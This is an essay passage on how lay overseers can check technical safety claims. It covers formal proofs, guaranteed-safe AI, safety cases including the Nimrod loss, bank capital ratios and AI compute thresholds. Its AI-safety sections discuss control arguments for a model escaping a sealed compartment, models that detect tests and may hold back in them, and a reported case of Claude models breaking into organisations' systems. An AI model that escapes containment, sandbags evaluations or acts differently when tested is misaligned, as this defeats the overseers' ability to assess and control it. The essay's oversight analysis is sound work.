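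This makes the project hard to compare with seL4, whose proof established what the system does, not only that it does not crash. But the team proved its claims about the compiled program, which is what a chip runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that this removes the compiler from the *trusted part*, though the models of the chip and of Linux remain in it. Anthropic published some of the proofs and trusted components and invited outsiders to check them.

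OpenNET describes another experiment in the same project, which shows how to test a specification. Claude wrote a program that runs a subset of Python and proved that the program follows a written specification of the language. The proof could not show that the specification was right, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both Claude's version and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. An overseer who cannot read a specification can at least ask whether anyone has run such a comparison.

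Easily produced proofs are useful even without a good specification, because trying to formalise software exposes bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but say it does not show that the software is correct. The main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than writing the proofs.

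### Must somebody read the proof?

Nobody is going to read 180 million lines of proof, which would take more than five years at one line a second, day and night. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that this kind of problem was fatal to program verification. They said mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result in other work, where a mistake would probably come to light. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody wants to do any of this with them. In a passage that Pollack quotes, they conclude that people can believe such a proof only "blindly as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

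Pollack agrees that trust in mathematics is social, but thinks that people can come to trust machine-checked proofs in this way too. People can read a small checker, argue about it, write rival checkers and run the same proof through all of them. Once they have good reason to trust the checker, they have good reason to trust the steps of any proof it accepts. Paulson wants people to be able to read the proof as well, because some sceptics will want assurance that does not depend on computers, and because readers may notice that a definition is wrong when the proof takes an unexpected turn.

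These replies address the steps of a proof better than its specification, and AI has made the specification harder to check. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, which is one reason for the new interest in proofs. But an agent may write the specification too. Keles notes that CompCert and seL4 both had bugs even though they went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them. He estimates that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine in the same way.

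De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong about the proof steps, since a few people can examine a small checker for everyone. They were closer to right about specifications, which need careful readers as much as any theorem does. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". An overseer with no training can insist on that by asking for the exact property, the exact program and a full list of assumptions.

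### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do to the world as well as about ordinary code. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their scheme has three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect everything outside it.
2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
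3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI system that manages a power grid, the specification might require the yearly chance of a general blackout to stay below one in 10,000. The overseer would have to trust a proof checker but would not have to understand the neural network. They could debate the specification in public, as legislators debate other safety limits.

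Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about something like human biology would need models and measurements far beyond what scientists have. Pollack had already written of ordinary computers that "we can never completely model the world". For the filtered room, the specification might be that no secret leaves, but the world model would have to cover cables, radio, sound, memory sticks, and an AI model that persuades an engineer to carry a file home.

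A proven risk of one in a million means little if there is a 1% chance that the world model has missed an important route to harm. Ord and colleagues made a similar point about the collider's safety report.

Supporters reply that the model need not be exact. It can be deliberately pessimistic and allow for anything that nobody has ruled out. Engineers can start with areas such as power grids, where they already have good models. They can also leave the AI system itself unproved and put a verified gatekeeper between it and the world to block any action not shown to be safe. These are sensible replies, but a gatekeeper that allows for every unknown will also block a lot of useful work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme under Dalrymple to develop the approach.

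The large AI-written proofs of 2026 are narrower in scope. Keles cites the library proofs and Google DeepMind's work on the Signal messaging app, which both concern ordinary code rather than the behaviour of an AI model. He compares software to a car. Engineers can specify an engine exactly but have no formula for a good seat, and programs become harder to specify the closer they are to their users. The conduct of an AI model that talks to the public is more like the seat. The sealed compartments that OpenAI uses for untrusted code are easier to specify, because engineers can formalise the requirement that nothing inside may write to a file outside. A legislator can also understand that requirement.

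## Safety cases as arguments an overseer can read

A proof that nothing in a sealed compartment can write to a file outside it leaves many questions unanswered, such as whether staff would respond to an alarm. In a safety case, the operator combines proofs, test results, drills and expert opinion in one written argument. An overseer may be unable to judge much of this evidence, but can at least see what each piece is meant to show.

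### How a safety case is built

*Safety cases* (2026), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, with the assumptions stated.

Suppose the company with the filtered room wants its staff to use a new AI model there for three months. Its top claim is that the chance of the model getting out and damaging somebody else's computers in that time is below 1%. The rest of the case might look like this:

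| Part of the case | Evidence | What a layperson can test | What rests on specialist judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: the chance that the model leaves its sealed compartment is at most 5% | 59 trials in which testers told it to try, with no escapes | The arithmetic, and whether the records show 59 trials | Whether one trial is as demanding as three months of real work |
| Claim: if it does leave, the chance that staff fail to cut the connection in time is at most 10% | 29 surprise drills, all successful | Staff reactions, by choosing the moment of a drill and timing it | Whether the detectors would notice a real escape |
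| Assumption: the model did its best in the trials | Studies of its reasoning and internal activity | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
| Assumption: the model and the room have not changed since the tests | Fingerprints of the model file and a log of changes | Whether fingerprints and dates match | Whether a recorded change matters |

The 59 trials work like the 59 ballots in the election audit, and by the same reasoning, a limit of 10% requires 29 drills. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.5%, which leaves another 0.5% for everything else that could go wrong. A specialist needs to approve the multiplication too, because a model capable of leaving its compartment may be harder to detect than the average drill suggests.

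A layperson can't establish that this case is sound, but might notice that it never mentions memory sticks. They can also see that the whole argument depends on the model having tried its hardest, and ask the company's engineers how they know that it did.

### Do diagrams help?

Authors can write a safety case as ordinary prose, as numbered claims or as a diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores using AI models to review safety cases, focuses on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because it is the most common kind of diagram. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) lists GSN's six elements: goals (the claims), strategies (ways of splitting a claim), solutions (the evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications. Arrows show which elements support a claim and which only give its context.

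In a diagram for the filtered room, a rectangle at the top would contain the main claim. A parallelogram below it would give the strategy, to argue separately about escape and response. Arrows would lead from there to the two narrower claims, and then to ovals for the trials and drills. Writers can mark a claim they have not yet supported as "undeveloped", and a reader can look for those marks without understanding the rest of the diagram. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) notes that the notation had no special way to show a rebuttal. A later version of the standard added one.

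The evidence that diagrams help readers is largely practitioners' opinions. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used structured notations. Many said the notations helped them and their colleagues organise information. Four had complaints, including one who said the extra elements distracted people from the premises and the reasoning. The interviews didn't test whether people find more faults in a diagram than in prose. An overseer could test this by planting the same faults in a diagram and a prose version of the same safety case, then giving each version to a different group of readers.

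### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Engineers had created the danger through three changes combined, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

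The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

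BAE Systems had listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73, but had not properly assessed it. The company left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

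Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

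Military safety cases in general had similar faults. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that consultants padded them to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants may never have seen the aircraft they were writing about. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed, and ONR adds that the complete document could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave also warned of "a false comfort in complexity" and said he had seen GSN diagrams several yards long.

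The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The armed services and their regulator would write the cases in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short case that those people could understand, backed by a single register of risks. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases.

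Excessive length and obscure language don't fully explain what went wrong. According to Haddon-Cave, the people who approved the work did so during a slide presentation. The presentation was in effect a short version of the safety case, and it misled them. They didn't need to understand fuel systems to ask how many hazards were still open.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's findings. According to a message in *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson has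 also suggested that regulators absorb the attitude of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

The objection is serious. If a company could write an equally convincing case for an unsafe system, reading the case should not change the overseer's confidence, q.

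Defenders of safety cases have disputed how common confirmation bias is. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. An engineer wrote in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that good assessors work in much the same way whether or not the rules require a safety case, that some companies present the same arguments under both systems, and that he or she had seen no systematic bias. This is one person's impression, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both systems equally. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that operators only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

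An overseer can ask an expert to look for flaws in the case, which is more useful than another approval. QinetiQ was called the independent adviser but did not do the work. An overseer can guard against this by asking which objections the reviewers raised and what the operator changed in response. If they raised no objections, the review may have been a formality.

Authors can also include objections in the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, they record each reason a claim might be false, called a *defeater*, and explain how they dealt with it. They also have to consider whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. For the filtered room, one defeater would be that the model held back during the trials. A layperson might be unable to judge the answer, but could see if it was missing. A biased author may still list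 only the doubts that are easy to answer, so outsiders need to be able to add their own.

Some researchers want to calculate overall confidence in a safety case from its structure, which would give the overseer a figure for q. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods gives trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

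### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments an AI developer might make into four kinds. Models have become much more capable since then, but the categories are still useful for working out who can check an argument.

A developer making an *inability* argument claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The argument is strong while it holds, and fairly easy to follow. A layperson can understand a long list of failed attempts, but can't tell whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities. The developer has to give up the argument as soon as a model succeeds. After Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, nobody could seriously argue that they were unable to do so.

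A *control* argument is a claim that safeguards would stop a capable model. How much of it an overseer can check depends on the safeguards. An overseer visiting the site can trace cables and time drills, but needs engineers to assess a filter. The filtered-room example combines an inability argument about escape with a control argument about the staff's response.

A *trustworthiness* argument is the claim that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not. If true, it covers even dangers that nobody thought to guard against. But it is very hard to establish, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. Specialists then have to look for evidence in the model's training and internal activity, and a layperson can check very little of that.

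The last kind, *deference*, is for AI systems far more powerful than those of 2024, and relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Human specialists, like laypeople, may then be unable to follow the advisers' reasons, but both groups can still examine the advisers' track record.

As models improve, developers lose the argument that laypeople can follow most easily and have to rely more on the others, so the choice of reviewers matters more.

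In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of any misaligned behaviour. Full safety cases were still only a goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

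OpenAI does much of the review of its safeguards itself. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began revising in August 2026, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for their work cover conflicts of interest, talks with employees, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also used an outside reviewer. METR reviewed its October 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

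Reviewers who work inside a company can see far more than those who read only what it publishes. But OpenAI set up these assessments itself, and the auditors in Gujarat became more honest under reforms that stopped factories from choosing who audited them. A regulator could preserve reviewers' inside access but choose the reviewers itself.

### A short document and a full one

When a system is complicated, it is hard to write a safety case that is both comprehensive and comprehensible to an overseer. Quotations of one Ministry of Defence standard differ on which of these it requires. Haddon-Cave quotes it as requiring a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case". The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority after his review, and that regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* cites the same standard with "comprehensible" in place of "comprehensive".

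Authors who want a short, clear case for the filtered room might leave out the assumption that the model did its best in the trials, because it is hard to explain. If that assumption is false, the 59 trials provide very little evidence. Authors who include everything may produce thousands of pages that nobody reads, and AI models now make such documents easy to write. ONR expects operators to say where they have used AI in a safety case.

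One solution is to write two documents. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, thought that a safety case could leave out some details if it listed the methods used and where to find the rest. ONR describes a similar arrangement for nuclear sites, with an overall report that readers can understand on its own and references to the supporting documents. ONR treats excessive detail in the overall report as a sign of a poor safety case. However, it mainly has in mind readers who run and maintain the plant, and a summary written for them may still be too technical for a legislator.

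Separating the documents does not guarantee a clear argument. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases too often collected evidence without connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. A short document can also mislead, as the Nimrod presentation did, so the overseer needs some way to check it against the full one.

The overseer can start by deciding what the summary must contain, including the number of open hazards, the main assumptions, the most serious unanswered doubts and any objections from reviewers. Each claim should cite a particular page of the full case, and a fingerprint of the full file would show whether anybody had changed it since the summary was written. The reviewers should also confirm in writing that the summary omits nothing that could change the decision, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the worst hazard.

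AI developers already publish some short documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's internal practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. A citizen can read it, but needs somebody with access to the internal records to confirm that OpenAI follows it.

A layperson with access to the full case can also check it by sampling. 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were still open, so someone who picked five at random would have had a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard. Finding one might have been enough to stop the handover.

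But the same check would have been much less useful after the ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable", because the entry would have looked finished. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single mistake. If one of 100 hazards has been misjudged, a sample of ten has only a 10% chance of including it. For the few hazards that could destroy the aircraft, the overseer should choose a specialist to read every entry in full and answer plain questions in writing, such as what would happen if fuel reached the hot duct.

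## Simple numerical limits against detailed risk measures

An overseer who cannot find a specialist to read every entry can instead set a *proxy limit*, a cap on an easily measured number that stands in for a danger that is hard to measure. Police cannot measure how far drink has impaired a driver's judgement, so they measure the alcohol in the driver's breath. Arms-control treaties cap the number of missiles and bombers. The gate in the filtered room lets out at most 100 gigabytes a day because the company fears that somebody will steal an AI model, and a large model takes up a lot of gigabytes.

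The gate's limit has obvious weaknesses. A stolen password gets through because it takes up only a few bytes. A thief who knows the limit can steal a 1,000-gigabyte model within 11 days by sending 99 gigabytes a day. The gate also blocks 150 gigabytes of harmless weather data. A good filter would handle all three cases better, but the inspector can't tell whether the one in use does.

### Why a cruder rule can win

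Economists usually prefer taxing a harmful activity to restricting it, because those who gain most from the activity can pay the tax and carry on. Glaeser and Shleifer argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) that this overlooks the cost of enforcement. Their example is Sunday alcohol sales. If the state taxes these sales more heavily, a shop can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to investigate to find out. If the state bans them, the inspector only has to drive past, and any passer-by who sees the shop open can complain.

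In the model, an enforcer gains A from proving a breach and pays c to prove it in court. Discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K, while anyone can see a breach of the ban at no cost. The enforcer will therefore pursue tax cheats only if A is greater than K + c, but will enforce the ban whenever A is greater than c.

Suppose A is 10, c is 4 and K is 8. The enforcer will enforce a ban, at a cost of 4, but not a tax, at a cost of 12. Suppose also that every factory in an industry does 100 of harm by polluting, and that half of them earn 150 from it and the other half earn 20. Leaving out the cost of enforcement, as Glaeser and Shleifer do, the possible results are:

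| Rule | Which factories operate | Average net benefit per factory |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 100, enforced | Only the high earners | 25 |
| Ban, enforced | None | 0 |
| Tax of 100, not enforced | All | −15 |

The tax would be the best rule if it were enforced, but here it would not be. The ban is better than an unenforced tax only because the pollution does so much harm. If the low earners made 60 instead of 20, unrestricted pollution would bring an average net benefit of 5, and the ban would be worse than no rule. A government could also get the tax enforced by paying enforcers more for each conviction, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that this encourages false accusations.

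Glaeser and Shleifer's argument is strongest where neighbours, competitors or employees can enforce a crude rule, and weaker where people can easily get round it. They accept that this happens, and mention that when Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts.

The general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A number that reliably tracks a danger tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to manage the number. An overseer who picks a proxy for its past record should therefore expect it to track the danger less reliably once it is used as a limit. Bank regulators have used both a simple ratio and a detailed one, so they have had the chance to see how much less reliable each becomes.

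### Two banks, two ratios

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, its owners' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The *leverage ratio* is capital divided by total assets. The *risk-weighted ratio* is capital divided by a smaller total, in which safer assets count for less. Suppose government bonds have a weight of 0% and business loans a weight of 100%:

| | Bank North | Bank South |
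|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | £80 billion | £20 billion |
| Business loans | £20 billion | £80 billion |
| Capital | £5 billion | £5 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 5% | 5% |
| Risk-weighted assets | £20 billion | £80 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 25% | 6.25% |

The leverage ratio makes the banks look equally safe, although South has four times as many risky loans. The risk-weighted ratio reflects this difference, and under a minimum of 8%, South would have to raise another £1.4 billion of capital or cut its lending. But the risk-weighted ratio can mislead if its weights are wrong. If the bonds lose 7% of their value, North loses £5.6 billion, which wipes out its capital despite a ratio of 25%.

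The two ratios also differ in who can check them. Anybody with a bank's published accounts can work out its leverage ratio, though accounting rules differ enough between countries to affect comparisons. Risk-weighted ratios were once nearly as easy. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) recall that Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on bank capital, ran to 30 pages and that a banker could apply it with pen and paper. Basel II (2004) ran to 347 pages and let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. By 2012, a large bank might have to make several million calculations, using models that often drew on no more than 20 or 30 years of data. Haldane and Madouros cite a survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or did not trust the results.

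### Which ratio predicted failure in 2008

Haldane and Madouros compared the leverage and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them collapsed or needed government help. On average, the leverage ratios of those 37 had been 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors'.

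Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, including 42 that failed. For both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, they looked for the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. A leverage cut-off of 4.15% correctly flagged 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best gap for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points. At those rates, a little over half of the banks below the leverage cut-off failed, compared with fewer than one in five above it.

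UBS, which the Swiss authorities had to support, had a leverage ratio of just 1.7%, although some of its other indicators looked healthy. The American bank Wachovia had a comfortable ratio of 5.6% but still failed, partly because it held many risky mortgages, which the leverage ratio counts like any other asset.

These results are weaker evidence against detailed measures than they first appear. The two studies came from the same research project and cover many of the same banks, so the second does little to confirm the first. Aikman and colleagues chose each cut-off knowing which banks had failed. Most importantly, the risk-weighted ratios came from Basel I, which used a few fixed weights. The studies therefore compared a very simple measure with a fairly simple one and did not test the banks' own models.

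The ranking also reversed in Haldane and Madouros's sample of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure in this sample, but the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. This may be because small banks have simpler assets, which are easier to weight correctly. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* found a similar divide among 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

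Another possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets. Aikman and colleagues also found the leverage ratio less useful for the American banks in their sample. If this explanation is right, the ratio predicted failure best where regulators did not enforce it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Aikman and colleagues simulated the more detailed approach using records of company defaults from 1920 to 2011. Their simulated bank estimated the chance of default from the previous five years. After a calm period the estimate fell, so the bank had to hold less capital, and it had too little when the next wave of defaults came. The method should have left the bank short of capital once in 1,000 years, but it did so about once in 100. Fixed weights never left the whole portfolio short, partly because they required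 more capital. They still did better than the detailed approach when the researchers scaled them down to require the same amount on average.

The detailed method met its target once it had about 20 years of data, and it did better than the fixed weights on the riskiest loans. Setting a minimum for each estimated chance of default also improved it a great deal. So a detailed measure can work well with enough data and a simple minimum on its estimates, though a long record helps less if the economy has changed in the meantime.

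### Gaming the detailed measure and the simple one

A bank that designs its own risk models can also game them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined German loans after Basel II came into use in 2007. Regulators approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold.

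Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap, though they acknowledge other possible interpretations. The banks did not charge lower interest on the loans with lower estimates, which suggests that they knew these loans were no safer. They understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

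Banks can respond to a leverage limit by taking more risk. Suppose regulators require a leverage ratio of at least 5%, and Bank North is exactly at the limit with £100 billion of assets. It can sell bonds and make riskier loans without raising more capital, until all £100 billion is in risky loans. If it also has to keep a risk-weighted ratio of 8%, it must stop when its loans reach £62.5 billion.

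Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, looked for this behaviour in European banks. In late 2009, regulators announced plans for an international leverage limit, which later became a minimum of 3%. Banks below that level then raised their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. But they also had to build up capital. The researchers combined these results with a statistical model of bank distress and estimated that the limit would make highly leveraged banks safer overall, even if the extra risk-taking were three times as large.

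Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2023), in *Leverage ratio and risk-taking*, compared British banks that had to meet a leverage limit with similar banks that did not. The banks under the limit did not increase the riskiness of their assets, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell relative to the other banks. Banks therefore seem to have gamed the simple limit only modestly, at least while the risk-weighted requirement also applied.

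Many regulators keep both ratios for this reason, but they disagree about which should usually bind. Haldane and Madouros wanted at least equal status for the leverage ratio, and thought the evidence for the largest banks might justify putting it first. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), in force since April 2026, instead eased the leverage requirement for the largest banks so that it would serve as a backstop. The agencies say the two ratios have "complementary roles", and they worried that a frequently binding leverage limit would discourage banks from low-risk business such as trading US government bonds.

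### Counting the compute in a training run

AI law also has a proxy limit, based on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from fragments of text called tokens. For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

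Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

which matches the figure Meta published.

An inspector who knows nothing about a model can roughly estimate the computation used to train it from the building where it was trained. Suppose the building contains 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training lasts 70 days. At a realistic 40% of full speed, the chips would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at full speed, they could perform only about 9.7 × 10²⁵, so the inspector can rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that building by counting chips and days, without seeing any code.

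The inspector does need to know that many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, which would double the maximum and take it past 10²⁶. The count also misses chips at other sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. An agreement to slow down AI development would therefore need accounts of how companies use their chips as well as a count.

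### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers starting in August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

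California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's technology department must advise by January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below California's.

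Neither law bans models above its threshold, so a wrongly flagged developer must do extra paperwork and testing but does not have to close. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute as this kind of first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can partly check it, and large training runs cost so much that the rule spares most small companies. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should decide what safeguards a model needs.

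In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker replies that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If they halved the compute needed every year, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train would fall below California's threshold in a little over three years. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

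In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

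R1 owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning after the main training run, and to working through problems at length before answering. The European and Californian laws both count further training towards their thresholds, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling part of the training "fine-tuning". But they do not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, even though more of it can make the same model more capable. Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that international agreements might have to cover this computation. OpenAI's proposal for safety documents depends on the kind of training as well as the amount.

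The evidence for compute thresholds is weaker than for the leverage ratio. Researchers could compare 42 failed banks with 74 survivors, but there is no comparable list of AI disasters. Existing evidence links compute to general ability, and the step from ability to harm rests largely on judgement. This is enough to justify a closer look at models above a threshold, but not to treat every model below it as safe.

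### Capability tests

Testers can measure a model's dangerous abilities more directly by asking it to break into a practice network or plan a laboratory procedure. A good test would catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses, and clear a large model that can only predict the weather. Tests could therefore be the stronger control, but they are much harder for an overseer to check.

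Scher and Thiergart describe what two countries would need in order to rely on tests of each other's models. The verifier has to know that the tested model is the one in use, the testing has to protect the developer's model and the verifier's questions, and the tests have to measure the right thing. Special chips that run only code both sides have approved could help with the first two problems, though they doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state. Even perfect chips would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Partly because of such difficulties, their report uses a compute threshold as a stand-in for a better rule, which would require developers to have an approved safety case.

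Recent models can also detect tests, as Rost pointed out. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model's suspicion makes the overseer less sure what a good result means, even though it does not prove that the model hid an ability or behaved unusually well. A count of operations does not depend on whether the model suspects a test.

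If a compute threshold decides which models get tested, it should probably be low, because even better tests can't catch a dangerous model that the threshold excludes. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten are dangerous. A high threshold selects 20 models for testing, including six of the dangerous ones, while a lower threshold selects 60, including nine. If testing catches two thirds of the dangerous models selected, it catches four with the high threshold and six with the lower one, which requires testing 40 more models.

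The overseer can also compare the two measures. A central bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements points out that before the 2008 crisis, banks' leverage rose to record levels while their risk weights made them appear to be getting safer. Similarly, a developer might train a new model with ten times as much compute as before and report that it is no better at hacking. The overseer would not know whether the training had failed, the tests were too easy or the model had held back, but would have good reason to send in a specialist before approving the model.

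## Arms control: rules and instruments that both sides can check

An overseer can send a specialist to check a company's test results, but a country can send inspectors to count its rival's missiles only if the rival has agreed in advance. The rival will refuse any inspection that exposes its secrets, so arms-control negotiators have often chosen what to limit based on what inspectors would be able to see. Inspectors cannot examine warheads without learning secrets, so engineers have tried to build instruments for checking them that both sides can trust.

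### A ban and a ceiling

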